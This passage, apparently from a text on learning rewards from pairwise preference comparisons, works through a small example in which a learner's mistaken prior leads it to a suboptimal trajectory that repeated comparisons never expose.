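Mistaken prior knowledge is more dangerous than any of these complications, because the dataset leaves out the comparisons that would expose it. Suppose the learner is sure that d is better than c in L, but the true reward for (L,c) is 6 instead of 1. The best trajectory is a-c, with a return of 8. The learner compares only a-d with b-c, correctly finds that a-d is better by 1, and chooses it, getting 3 less than the best return. Repeating the comparison makes the learner more certain of that difference but doesn't expose the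 mistake.
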